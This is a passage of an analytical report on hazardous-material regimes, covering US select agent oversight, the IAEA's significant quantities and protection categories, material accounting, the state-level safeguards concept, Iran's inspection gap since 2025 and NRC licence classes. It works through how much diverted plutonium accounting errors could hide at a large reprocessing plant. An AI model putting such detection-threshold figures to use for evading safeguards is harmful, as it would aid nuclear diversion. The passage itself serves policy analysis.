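At the end of 2024 the programme had 230 registered organisations. About half of them (119) were registered for Tier 1 agents, though Tier 1 contains a much smaller share of the select agents. The programme carried out 196 inspections that year. It did not suspend or revoke any registrations, but it referred one organisation to USDA investigators for failures in its inventory and records.

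The programme takes the small number of compliance problems as evidence that most laboratories follow the rules. That may be right, but penalties could also be rare because inspectors prefer to help laboratories fix problems. The report does not break down violations by tier, so readers cannot tell from it whether Tier 1 laboratories comply better than others.

Its figures on accidents are more informative. Laboratories reported 273 releases in 2024, a category that includes needle injuries and spills outside a safety cabinet, but nobody fell ill. Of the 945 people who received medical monitoring or treatment afterwards, 876 were at unregistered organisations, where staff may handle a sample before they know it contains a select agent. Laboratories also reported nine losses. They recovered one missing agent and attributed the other eight cases to poor record-keeping.

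Registration cannot protect select agents that a facility has forgotten it has. *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* describes at least 100 discoveries of select agents in unregistered facilities since 2003. In 2014, for example, staff found decades-old vials of smallpox virus in a storage room on NIH's campus in Maryland.

Inspection also depends on government funding. For several years up to 2024, both agencies issued at least 95% of their final inspection reports on time. In 2025, the Federal Select Agent Program issued 88% on time, and its 2026 summary mentions a lapse in funding at both departments that year.

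### The anthrax incidents of 2014 and 2015

Two of the programme's most serious failures involved government laboratories that worked with a Tier 1 agent. In June 2014, a CDC laboratory in Atlanta tried to kill anthrax bacteria with a chemical so that colleagues could use them to test a new identification method. Staff saw no growth in a sample after 24 hours and sent the material to laboratories with less protection. About a week later, a scientist noticed bacteria growing on a plate left in the incubator. CDC offered antibiotics to dozens of staff who might have been exposed, and none became ill. Its investigation found that the laboratory had no approved written plan for the work and had used a dangerous strain when a harmless one would have worked.

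In May 2015 a private laboratory found live anthrax in a supposedly dead sample from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah. Dugway had tried to kill the spores with radiation, but both the treatment and the tests for surviving spores were unreliable. The US Government Accountability Office later counted 575 shipments of live anthrax from Dugway to 194 laboratories and contractors between 2004 and 2015, though nobody fell ill.

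Background checks, guards and alarms could not have prevented either incident, because the staff involved had authorised access and meant no harm. Dead anthrax is not a select agent, so once a laboratory believed it had killed the spores, it treated them as exempt from every Tier 1 duty. The regime had weak controls on removing material from the top tier, despite strict controls on entry. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Program Reviews & Reports* lists a 90-day review, ordered by CDC's director, of the division that runs the agency's part of the programme. In 2017 the government began requiring laboratories to validate their methods of killing select agents and to keep certificates for the treated material. CDC proposed further rules on this in 2024 but left them for a separate decision.

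### Effects on research

Security rules can make it harder to develop treatments for the diseases they cover. *Pathogen Security* (2015) cites the microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman, who warned that this could leave society more vulnerable to biological threats.

M. Beatrice Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University looked for such an effect in a 2010 study in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They compared publications on anthrax and Ebola virus before and after the laws of 2001 and 2002, using *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that is not a select agent, as a control. After the laws, more scientists published on anthrax and Ebola, and more organisations worked together. But scientists also left the field faster, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research.

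The most striking change was a fall in output per dollar. Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, told The Scientist that anthrax researchers had published an average of 17 papers per $1 million of funding before 2002 but only three afterwards (*Biosecurity laws hobble research*). The cost per paper rose roughly two- to fivefold across the two pathogens, according to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show That the USA PATRIOT Act*.

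The laws probably account for only part of that increase. Graber's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* notes that the government also increased funding for this research after the attacks. New research groups take time to publish, and money spent on vaccine or drug development may produce fewer papers than basic research. Paper counts also don't measure the papers' quality or any thefts the rules prevented. The study came out before Tier 1 existed, so it cannot show how much the top tier's extra duties cost.

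## Nuclear material: significant quantities and protection categories

The select agent rules apply to a single vial of anthrax bacteria as much as to a freezer full, because bacteria multiply. Plutonium and uranium do not multiply, so regulators can sort them by weight, using two scales that people often confuse. The IAEA uses *significant quantities* to plan inspections that could reveal whether a state has diverted material from peaceful use to a bomb. Governments use *Categories I to III* to decide how well operators must guard material against theft.

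### The detection scale

The IAEA defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in processing. For uranium, the amount depends on enrichment, the share of the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, and most power reactors use fuel with 3 to 5 percent. Uranium with 20 percent or more counts as highly enriched.

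| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | One month; three months if irradiated |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month; three months if irradiated |
| Uranium below 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | One year |

The timeliness goal is the longest time that should pass before inspectors detect a diversion. Irradiated material has become intensely radioactive inside a reactor, and a state would have to separate out the plutonium or uranium before using it in a weapon. The goal is one year for uranium enriched to below 20 percent because the IAEA assumes that a state would need to enrich it further. These goals come from the IAEA's 2001 glossary, which allows longer goals in states where the agency has found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity.

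The goals are meant to match the time a well-prepared state would need to turn the material into metal weapon parts. The agency estimates one to three months for irradiated fuel and three to twelve months for uranium enriched to less than 20 percent, but only seven to ten days for plutonium already in metal form. A state could therefore convert this plutonium well within the one-month goal, which leaves the least warning for the most dangerous material.

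### The protection scale

INFCIRC/225, the IAEA's advice on guarding nuclear material, sorts the material into categories. A 1980 international convention uses the same kind of categories and binds the states that join it. DFAT, Australia's foreign affairs department, describes the two together as the accepted international standard. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reproduces the categories in *Appendix M to Part 110* of its rules. The weights below are for unirradiated material, and for uranium they count only the uranium-235.

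| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium, 20 percent or more | 5 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 5 kg | Over 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium, 10 to under 20 percent | – | 10 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 10 kg |
| Enriched uranium under 10 percent | – | – | 10 kg or more |

Spent fuel from ordinary power reactors normally falls in Category II. Other fuel can drop one category while it is too radioactive for a thief to handle safely.

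The convention's storage rules, which the NRC reprints in *Appendix E to Part 73*, get stricter with each category. Category III material needs an area with controlled access. Category II material needs constant surveillance by guards or electronic devices, and a physical barrier with a limited number of controlled entrances. Category I material also needs access limited to people vetted for trustworthiness, and guards who stay in close contact with response forces.

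### One stock on both scales

Suppose a research centre holds three kinds of unirradiated material:

| Stock | Uranium-235 | Significant quantities | Timeliness goal | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 kg of plutonium | – | 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5 | One month | I |
| 400 kg of uranium at 19.75 percent | 79 kg | 79 ÷ 75 = 1.05 | One year | II |
| 4,000 kg of uranium at 4.5 percent | 180 kg | 180 ÷ 75 = 2.4 | One year | III |

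Measured in significant quantities, the plutonium is the smallest stock, but it needs the strongest protection because a thief could carry it away and use it without an enrichment plant. The 4.5 percent uranium amounts to more than two significant quantities, but a thief would have to move four tonnes of metal and then enrich it. Inspectors still count it because a state with its own enrichment plant could enrich it further.

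### Balancing the books

Inspectors check for diversion partly by auditing accounts. An operator divides its plant into areas, records everything that enters and leaves each one, and periodically measures what is there. The difference between the books and the measurement is called material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

If an area starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 60 kg, it should have 90 kg left according to its records. If the operator finds 89 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 1 kg. For countable items such as sealed fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero, and any other result requires an investigation. In plants that process liquids and powders, MUF is almost never zero, because every measurement has error and some material sticks to pipes and equipment. Inspectors therefore compare MUF with its expected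 measurement error.

This works poorly at a large reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent fuel to recover plutonium. *Study on Japan's Nuclear Materials* puts the planned output of Japan's Rokkasho plant at 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. If the plant balances its plutonium accounts once a year with a standard error of 1 percent, a common benchmark for such plants, the error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

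The IAEA's 2001 glossary caps the false alarm rate at about 5 percent and treats a 90 percent chance of detection as high. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a 5 percent false alarm rate means raising the alarm only when MUF exceeds 1.64 × 80 = 132 kg. Someone would have to remove about 234 kg, or 29 significant quantities, to have a 90 percent chance of triggering the alarm. Removing a single significant quantity would trigger it about 6 percent of the time, barely more than the false alarm rate.

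Operators can improve on this by balancing their plutonium accounts more often, so that less plutonium passes through between measurements. But inspectors cannot establish from the accounts alone that a plant of this size has lost less than one bomb's worth, so they also use seals, cameras and their own samples.

Japan's older Tokai plant shows how large the discrepancies can get. In January 2003, an official said the plant had extracted 6,890 kg of plutonium since 1977, 206 kg less than the original estimate, Dawn reported. The shortfall was about 3 percent of the total, or 26 significant quantities. Japan attributed most of it to poor measurements and miscalculation. According to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*, the IAEA said it remained confident that nobody had diverted any material, and it worked with the plant on better methods. The original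 accounts could not have ruled out a diversion, so the IAEA's confidence had to rest on other evidence as well.

### Are the significant quantities too high?

The values are based on analyses from the 1960s. An expert group recommended them to the IAEA in 1977 as provisional guidelines, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, a US think tank. They were intended to reflect what a state would need for its first bomb. The values in the 2022 glossary are the same as those in the 2001 edition.

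Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed for Pure Fission Nuclear Weapons*, argued for cutting the significant quantities about eightfold, to 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235. Both worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group. They said that US weapon designers had known since around 1950 how to build weapons with much less material, and that many states could now do the same. They also objected to raising the threshold to allow for processing losses, because a state could recover much of the lost material. They thought the threshold should be well below one bomb's worth, since a state could take a little from each of several plants.

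They illustrated the effect of a lower threshold with a hypothetical fuel plant in which 15 kg of plutonium a year gets stuck in the equipment. The operator can estimate this amount only to within 10 percent. After five years, the possible error is 7.5 kg, close to the current significant quantity, and the IAEA would start to worry. With a threshold of 1 kg, it would have to ask for a shutdown and clean-out within the first year.

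The IAEA's head of safeguards replied in 1994 that repeated reviews, taking account of technology and cost, had not found enough reason to change the values. He added that inspectors have some chance of detecting a diversion of any size, even one smaller than a significant quantity. But an IAEA spokesman told *The Wall Street Journal* that the agency had known for some time that the figures were too high, but "we are in the hands of our member states". Lower thresholds could easily double the agency's inspection budget, then $68 million a year.

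Others objected for different reasons. An executive at a US subsidiary of British Nuclear Fuels, which reprocessed spent fuel, said the real aim was to shut down her industry. Carson Mark, who had led weapons design at the Los Alamos laboratory, doubted that terrorists could make a weapon with as little material as expert designers could. His point is more relevant to the protection categories, because significant quantities concern states.

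The IAEA largely conceded the technical point, so the dispute was, and still is, mainly about money. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, estimates that halving the plutonium figure to 4 kg would require inspections about twice as often, which makes any change politically contentious for an agency chronically short of funds. A lower figure would help less at the largest plants, where measurement error is already many times the current figure, than at small plants that can measure their stock accurately.

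Outsiders can't easily tell how well the agency meets even its present goals. FDD (2017), a Washington think tank, criticised it for leaving these results out of its annual safeguards report. Since 2010, the report has also omitted the agency's performance in verifying direct-use material (plutonium and highly enriched uranium).

The protection categories have been just as stable. In 1989 the IAEA noted that several member states wanted the category table reviewed as soon as possible, but Category I still begins at 2 kg of plutonium, as it did in the 1980 convention.

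### The 20 percent line

The line between low and highly enriched uranium began as a compromise about exports. In 1954 the United States was preparing to supply research reactors to other countries. Brown and Glaser, in *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium* (2016), trace the line to a memorandum by Lawrence Hafstad, the official in charge of reactor development. Hafstad considered uranium enriched up to 10 percent safe to export in any amount. Because higher enrichment improved reactor performance, he was willing to allow exports enriched up to 20 percent, but only if a country's total stock stayed below a limit. At 20 percent enrichment, that limit was 31 kg.

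The limit on a country's total stock did not last. A typical exported reactor held 20 to 30 kg of uranium at 20 percent, so a country with two of them, or with one and some spent fuel, could exceed it. In 1958 the United States dropped the enrichment limit as well and began to export weapon-grade uranium, almost 18 tonnes of it by 1978. Concern about the spread of nuclear weapons led it to restore the 20 percent limit in the late 1970s, but nobody revived the limit on the total stock, which had originally justified the 20 percent threshold.

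The 20 percent threshold also creates a cliff effect. A stock of 100 kg of uranium at 20 percent enrichment contains 20 kg of uranium-235, which is 0.8 of a significant quantity, with a one-month detection goal and Category I protection. At 19.75 percent, the same stock is only 0.26 of a significant quantity, with a one-year goal and Category II protection. Another IAEA unit, the effective kilogram, avoids this jump because it is the weight of uranium multiplied by the square of its enrichment (Arms Control Wonk 2012). The two stocks come to 4.0 and 3.9 effective kilograms.

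The sharp change in requirements at 20 percent enrichment mattered less when only research reactors used fuel just below that level. Many new power reactor designs need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), usually defined as 10 to just under 20 percent, and most designers prefer 19.75 percent. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) argued in *Science* that a weapon is practical well below 20 percent, and that a single power reactor might contain enough HALEU for one, since many designs need hundreds or thousands of kilograms. If so, a country with such fuel might be able to build a bomb without enriching it further.

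They asked for a new, independently reviewed study by US weapons laboratories and proposed keeping power reactor fuel below 10 to 12 percent enrichment. If reactors kept using higher enrichments, they wanted any amount large enough for a weapon to have Category I protection, which aims to prevent theft rather than detect it early, as Category II does.

The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body, replied that research reactors had used HALEU for more than 60 years with no evidence that anyone had tried to divert it. It also objected to the United States changing an international standard on its own, and said that Kemp and colleagues had decided the result of the study in advance. The safety record is reassuring about research reactors, but it is weak evidence about power reactors that hold far more fuel.

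Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, made a stronger case about the drawbacks of a 12 percent enrichment limit. They pointed out that it would rule out some very small reactors and make uranium-fuelled fast reactors impossible. Designers of fast reactors might turn to plutonium instead, which could be worse for proliferation. Cosgrove and Read also doubted that the simple calculation behind the *Science* article was valid for HALEU, but they agreed that a new study was reasonable.

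In January 2025, the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, wrote that the agency was finalising plans to commission a report from the National Academies (NNSA, 2025). A new administration took office that month, but IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025) said the study was still expected to go ahead. Lyman, who co-wrote the *Science* article, has since worked on how much HALEU should count as Category I, in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (2025).

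NNSA is also helping to supply the fuel by diluting surplus highly enriched uranium into HALEU for industry, according to its *DNN Sentinel* (2026). *Nuclear Fuel* (2026), a report by the US government's audit office, GAO, found that supplies might still fall short of near-term demand. A lower enrichment limit would probably be cheaper to introduce before companies have built many reactors around 19.75 percent fuel.

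### States with very little material

Many states have no reactors and hardly any nuclear material. The IAEA offers them a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the usual inspection and reporting duties. To qualify, a state must keep its holdings within limits that include about 1 kg of plutonium and 10 tonnes of natural uranium.

A serious weakness of the original version was that it left the IAEA with little means of checking whether a state was below the limits. It suspended the state's duty to give the IAEA an initial report of its nuclear material, as well as the agency's right to make routine inspections. A state could also wait to tell the IAEA about a new nuclear facility until six months before bringing material into it.

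The IAEA's board revised the protocol in September 2005. The new version restores the initial report and the right to inspect, and requires a state to tell the agency as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. States that already have or plan a facility cannot use the revised protocol.

The board could not impose the new version on states that had already signed the old one, because each state has to agree to the change. On June 30, 2020, almost 15 years later, 63 states had the revised protocol in force and 31 still had the original, according to Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center (2022). In September 2022, the IAEA's member states were still calling on the remaining states to accept the change, according to Hiroshima for Peace.

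## The IAEA state-level concept: inspection effort fitted to the state

Significant quantities define how much missing material would matter, but not how inspectors should divide their time between countries. For decades the IAEA planned inspections by facility, so similar reactors received similar inspections whichever countries they were in. Since the 1990s it has gradually moved to planning for each state as a whole, an approach it calls the state-level concept. Now the amount of inspection a state receives depends partly on what it could do with its nuclear industry, how much access it gives and what inspectors have found there.

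### Inspecting by facility

The older method started from a state's list of its nuclear material and facilities. A country that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as a state without nuclear weapons must conclude a *comprehensive safeguards agreement* with the IAEA covering all its nuclear material in peaceful use. The state declares what it has, and inspectors check the material and facilities against its accounts.

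In the late 1980s the IAEA developed a manual, the Safeguards Criteria, to decide how much checking each facility needed. Mayhew, a researcher at a Vienna think tank, describes it in *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today* (2021) as a checklist with 13 chapters for different types of facility. For each type and quantity of material, the criteria specified how often inspectors should visit and what they should do. They also set the chance of detecting a diversion at 20, 50 or 90 percent, depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection.

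The criteria assumed that any state might be able to turn diverted material into a bomb. They treated states equally but took little account of what else each state had or lacked, and they directed inspectors only to places the state had declared.

Iraq ran a large secret nuclear programme while under a comprehensive safeguards agreement. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors acting under a UN Security Council resolution found that Iraq had been working on four ways to enrich uranium and had separated plutonium on a laboratory scale. Mayhew cites one estimate that Iraq could have built a weapon by autumn 1993 if nobody had found the programme.

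In its report for 1990, the IAEA concluded that the material under its safeguards remained in peaceful use or was otherwise accounted for, but this conclusion covered only material that states had declared. The agency acknowledged in its next report that a state could break its safeguards agreement without being detected, particularly at undeclared sites.

The agency already had some legal power to look further, because comprehensive agreements apply to *all* of a state's peaceful nuclear material and allow special inspections beyond the routine ones. Before 1992, however, the IAEA had formally invoked its power to make special inspections only three times, always at declared locations. In February 1992 its board confirmed that the agreements also cover undeclared material. From then on, the agency tried to verify that a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. It soon found signs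 that North Korea had reprocessed more fuel than it had declared.

### The Additional Protocol and the broader conclusion

A comprehensive agreement does not guarantee inspectors the information and access they need to check that a declaration is complete. In 1997 the board approved a model *Additional Protocol*, a further, voluntary agreement. A state with a protocol must tell the IAEA about every stage of its nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste. It must also declare related research that uses no nuclear material, and its manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site at short notice and can take environmental samples elsewhere.

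If a state has both agreements, the IAEA can eventually draw what it calls the *broader conclusion* that all of the state's nuclear material, declared or not, remained in peaceful use. To do so, the agency must find no sign of diverted declared material or of undeclared material or activities. It reconsiders the conclusion every year, and a state can lose it. *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (IAEA, 2020) records one such case. Without an Additional Protocol, a state can get only the narrower conclusion that its *declared* material remained in peaceful use, however well it cooperates.

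According to the IAEA, 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements in force during 2024, and 137 of these also had Additional Protocols. The table combines the IAEA's figures with a breakdown by JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency.

| Agreements in force | States | IAEA conclusion for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful use |
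| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol | 61 | Declared material remained in peaceful use; evaluation continues |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 31 | Declared material remained in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive agreement with the original small quantities protocol | 15 | None |

The last row is new. A year earlier, the IAEA still drew conclusions for states that had kept the original small quantities protocol, which suspends routine inspections, but it no longer does. The IAEA reported that the number of states with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol had risen to 138 by June 2025.

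The IAEA also works in eight states without comprehensive agreements. Five are the nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT, which let the agency inspect selected civilian facilities. The other three are outside the treaty and accept inspection only of specified items. The lightest legal obligations therefore fall on countries that already have nuclear weapons.

### How the IAEA plans for a state

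The IAEA set out its procedure in two reports to its board, *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013) and the *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). One motive was that the agency's workload was growing faster than its resources. In the five years before the second report, the amount of material under safeguards grew by 14 percent and the agency took on 136 more facilities and other locations.

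The agency considers six *state-specific factors*:

- the state's agreements and the conclusion the IAEA has drawn about it
- its nuclear industry and related technical capabilities
- the quality of its national (or regional) system of nuclear accounting
- whether the IAEA can use certain methods there, such as remote cameras or unannounced inspections
- how well the state and the agency cooperate
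- the agency's past experience of inspecting there

Staff use the first two factors in *acquisition path analysis*, which identifies technically plausible ways the state could obtain material for a bomb. They do not judge whether the state intends to do so. Staff break each path into steps and set a technical objective for detecting each step. For each objective, they then choose measures that could achieve it, if possible more than one, so that they can compare costs.

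The 2014 report gives the example of a state with a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor. It could secretly make plutonium by placing pieces of uranium, called targets, in the reactor. The measures in the last column are typical of those the IAEA uses for such objectives.

| Step on the path | Technical objective | Possible measures |
|---|---|---|
| Take uranium from the declared conversion plant | Detect the diversion | Audits and inspections |
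| Make targets at a secret workshop | Detect undeclared manufacturing | Satellite images, trade data, visits under the Additional Protocol |
| Irradiate the targets in the declared reactor | Detect misuse of the reactor | Inspections, checks of the reactor's design |
| Extract the plutonium at a secret plant | Detect undeclared reprocessing | Environmental samples, review of the state's research |

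To prioritize objectives, staff consider how capable the state is of following the path, how close the material is to being usable in a weapon, how many paths an objective covers and how effectively the agency can pursue it. The results go into a *state-level approach*, which staff use to write each year's plan of inspections and desk work.

For each state, a group of specialists then compares inspectors' findings with the state's declarations and outside information. States submit about 700,000 accounting entries a year, which make up the largest share of the evidence. The group looks for contradictions, such as a building in a satellite image that is missing from the state's site map, and asks the government to explain them. An internal committee reviews the group's report and advises the Director General, who reports the agency's conclusion about each state to the board.

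### Two states with the same reactor

Suppose states A and B each have one power reactor of the same design, a pond for spent fuel, and no declared reprocessing plant. In both, a plausible path to a bomb is to remove spent fuel and extract its plutonium at a secret plant. State A has an Additional Protocol and the broader conclusion, while B has only a comprehensive agreement.

In B, the IAEA pursues every technical objective on every plausible path each year, and the old facility criteria still largely determine how often inspectors visit the reactor. These criteria call for detecting a diversion of spent fuel within three months. We assume this means four visits a year, one for a full stocktake and three for shorter checks. The agency has to look for a secret reprocessing plant mainly through satellite images, publications and the government's answers to its questions. A special inspection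 is possible but rare.

In A, the agency can select which objectives to pursue in a given year. It might keep the stocktake but replace the three shorter checks with one, at short notice, in a randomly chosen quarter. Inspectors would then have about a one-in-three chance of checking the pond in any given quarter between stocktakes, so they might discover a diversion months later than in B. The agency can tolerate the delay because spent fuel is useless for a bomb until someone reprocesses it, and the agency has much better evidence that A has no secret reprocessing plant. It might use some of the time it saves to take samples at A's research institutes.

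The numbers of visits are invented, but the difference in method comes from the 2013 report. B gets twice as many reactor visits because it has given the agency less access to the rest of the country, not because inspectors suspect its government. A's plan could also become stricter if A built shielded laboratories suitable for handling spent fuel, because reprocessing would then be easier and the agency would give detecting it a higher priority.

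The 2014 report measures the savings in shares of the safeguards budget rather than inspection days. The 53 states that then had both the broader conclusion and individual plans held 75 percent of all material under safeguards but accounted for about 50 percent of the budget. The 55 states with only comprehensive agreements held 2 percent of the material and accounted for more than 20 percent of the budget. Relative to the material held, spending on this second group was at least 15 times as high as on the first.

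Most of that gap probably has other causes. Large nuclear industries are cheaper to inspect per tonne, and the more expensive group included Iran, which already needed an unusual amount of inspection. A better test would compare the same states before and after they received individual plans.

The agency finished updating the first 53 plans in 2016, according to a paper published by NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear security. It then extended the method to states without the broader conclusion. By the end of 2019, 131 states had state-level approaches, and those states held 97 percent of the safeguarded material in states with comprehensive agreements.

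### The dispute of 2012 to 2014

The IAEA first used the term "state-level concept" in a report to its board in 2004, but Mayhew found no serious challenge to the concept until a board meeting in June 2012. By then, a senior official had given a speech that made a gradual change sound like a new policy, and the agency had described working procedures that it had not consulted the board about. The board had also found Syria in breach of its safeguards agreement in 2011, largely on the basis of US intelligence, which made some governments uneasy about where the agency got its information.

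Russia was the most prominent critic. Its ambassador, Berdennikov (2014), summarised the objections in *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*. He argued that under the old criteria, the type of facility and the material in it determined the inspections, which left little room for politics. If staff could adjust the effort for each state, inspections might become a way to pressure some countries and reward others for loyalty. Governments might also feed the agency false allegations, or use it to check their own intelligence.

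Some other states thought it unfair to consider the quality of a state's accounting system, because developing countries were the least likely to have an advanced one. Others feared that the IAEA would use the concept to obtain Additional Protocol powers in states that had never accepted a protocol. Supporters included the Vienna Group of Ten, made up mostly of European governments, which urged all members to back the concept.

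The Director General, Yukiya Amano, replied with the 2013 report, only 11 pages long. Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, called the response to the report "decidedly vitriolic". The agency had contributed to the confusion because its senior officials gave conflicting accounts of whether the new concept differed from the existing arrangements for states with the broader conclusion.

The IAEA spent much of the following year consulting its members and held six technical meetings. The 2014 report, more than 60 pages long, went down much better. Members then negotiated some of its assurances into a resolution, as the IAEA (2014) record of their discussions shows, and adopted it by consensus that September. Between them, the report and resolution established that:

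- the concept creates no new rights or duties and does not replace the Additional Protocol
- the agency will use only the six listed factors and will exclude political considerations
- path analysis covers how a state could obtain material, not how it could build a weapon
- accounting and inspections on the ground remain the core of safeguards
- a state must agree to the practical arrangements for inspection measures on its territory

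Most of these points restated limits the IAEA said it already observed. The last was a bigger concession, which Berdennikov called "a serious improvement". But Russia did not get everything it wanted. It had asked the agency to disclose the origin of outside information and defend that information openly before the board. It also wanted the board to decide what to do when a state without an Additional Protocol failed to explain signs of undeclared activity.

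### How objective is the method?

The IAEA describes all six factors as objective. This is true of some, such as which agreements are in force. Berdennikov disputed three of the others because he thought that almost anything could count as a "related" technical capability, and that cooperation and past experience depended on the opinions of the agency's staff.

The agency answers that its staff record facts. To assess cooperation, they check whether reports arrive on time, whether inspectors get visas and access, and how the state responds to questions. But someone still has to decide how much a late report matters compared with a refused visit, and how many inspections the difference justifies. The 2014 report does not assign weights to the factors. The agency discusses the relevant parts of a plan with the state concerned but keeps the full plan internal, so governments cannot easily check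 whether similar states get similar treatment.

Independent researchers disagree about how much this matters. Mayhew considers the fear of political bias unfounded, partly because the IAEA quickly rejected false information that the United States used to justify invading Iraq in 2003. The agency also acts on an allegation only if it concerns a specific location that inspectors can check. This is good evidence that it will reject bad intelligence even from a very powerful member, but weaker evidence about consistency, because it does not show whether two groups of staff would write the same plan for the same state. When Mark Hibbs asked about subjectivity for the Carnegie Endowment (2012), the IAEA's experts were confident there was no problem, while others were less sure.

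The rules limit the damage a biased plan could do. In states without the broader conclusion, the facility criteria remain the main basis for inspections at declared sites, and the safeguards agreement caps any increase. Staff have the most discretion in deciding how far to reduce inspections for states with the broader conclusion. A biased plan is therefore more likely to give one state too much relief than to subject another to unlimited inspections. The old method was more uniform, but it failed to detect Iraq's programme.

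### Iran since June 2025

A state-level plan is of little use if inspectors cannot carry it out. In mid-2025, Iran had a comprehensive safeguards agreement but was not fully implementing an Additional Protocol. IAEA head Rafael Grossi said that Iran had more than 400 kg of highly enriched uranium and that the agency could not give assurance that Iran's nuclear programme was exclusively peaceful.

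On June 12, 2025, Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on June 13, but Israel started bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined the attacks. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

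Access partly recovered for a time. In a *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the board that September, the United States welcomed an agreement between Iran and the IAEA to resume inspections. The IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities by November. But another war began on February 28, 2026, and nuclear facilities were attacked again, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the only inspections in the latest quarter had been at the Bushehr power plant. Inspectors have not entered the bombed sites since June 2025.

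Iran had enriched most of the missing uranium to about 60 percent. At that level, 400 kg contains 240 kg of uranium-235, almost ten significant quantities. The IAEA normally aims to detect diversion of such material within a month. By November 2026, it had been unable to verify the stock for about 17 months.

Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV, reported in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) that Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, argued that holding Iran responsible for the lost monitoring reverses cause and effect. Grossi told the UN Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). The attacks interrupted the inspections, but Iran's refusal to grant access has prolonged the gap. The United States, Britain, France and Germany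 say Grossi has repeatedly confirmed that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning.

The state-level method can make the missing uranium a top priority, but it gives the agency no way to enter a site without Iran's cooperation. The IAEA can only report the problem to governments, whereas a national licensing authority could order a plant to close or, under a comparable regime for AI, order a developer to stop training a model. Earlier Security Council resolutions against Iran were back in effect by November 2025, as the United States told the board, but a year later inspectors were still shut out of the bombed sites.

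## Nuclear facility licences: classes, hazard categories and resident inspectors

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can order a civilian nuclear plant to close. It sorts facilities by their purpose and the material they hold, then sorts power reactors again by how well their owners run them. The Department of Energy supervises safety at most of its own laboratories and weapons plants, and sorts them mainly by how much radioactive material an accident could release.

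### Licence classes

US law separates commercial reactors from those used for research. A large power reactor produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, whereas a university reactor often produces one megawatt or less and holds a tiny fraction of the radioactive material. The Atomic Energy Act therefore limits the NRC's regulation of research reactors to what safety and security require. A research reactor counts as a "test reactor", which brings some extra duties, if it produces more than 10 megawatts, or more than one megawatt and has certain riskier features, such as a large space for experiments inside the core.

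A small research reactor still needs a licence, licensed operators, and security and emergency plans, but it has no resident inspector and no quarterly performance rating. The law requires the NRC's independent advisory committee to review applications for power and test reactors, but not for small research reactors. NRC inspectors normally visit every two years if the reactor is below two megawatts, and every year if it is larger.

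The NRC sorts fuel factories by their material, on a scale close to the international protection categories. The strictest class starts at 5 kg on this formula, which counts only the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium:

formula quantity = uranium-235 + 2.5 × (plutonium + uranium-233)

A plant with 3 kg of uranium-235 and 0.8 kg of plutonium reaches the threshold exactly (3 + 2.5 × 0.8 = 5), although neither amount would reach it alone. Factories that make ordinary power reactor fuel are in the lowest class.

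### From application to operation

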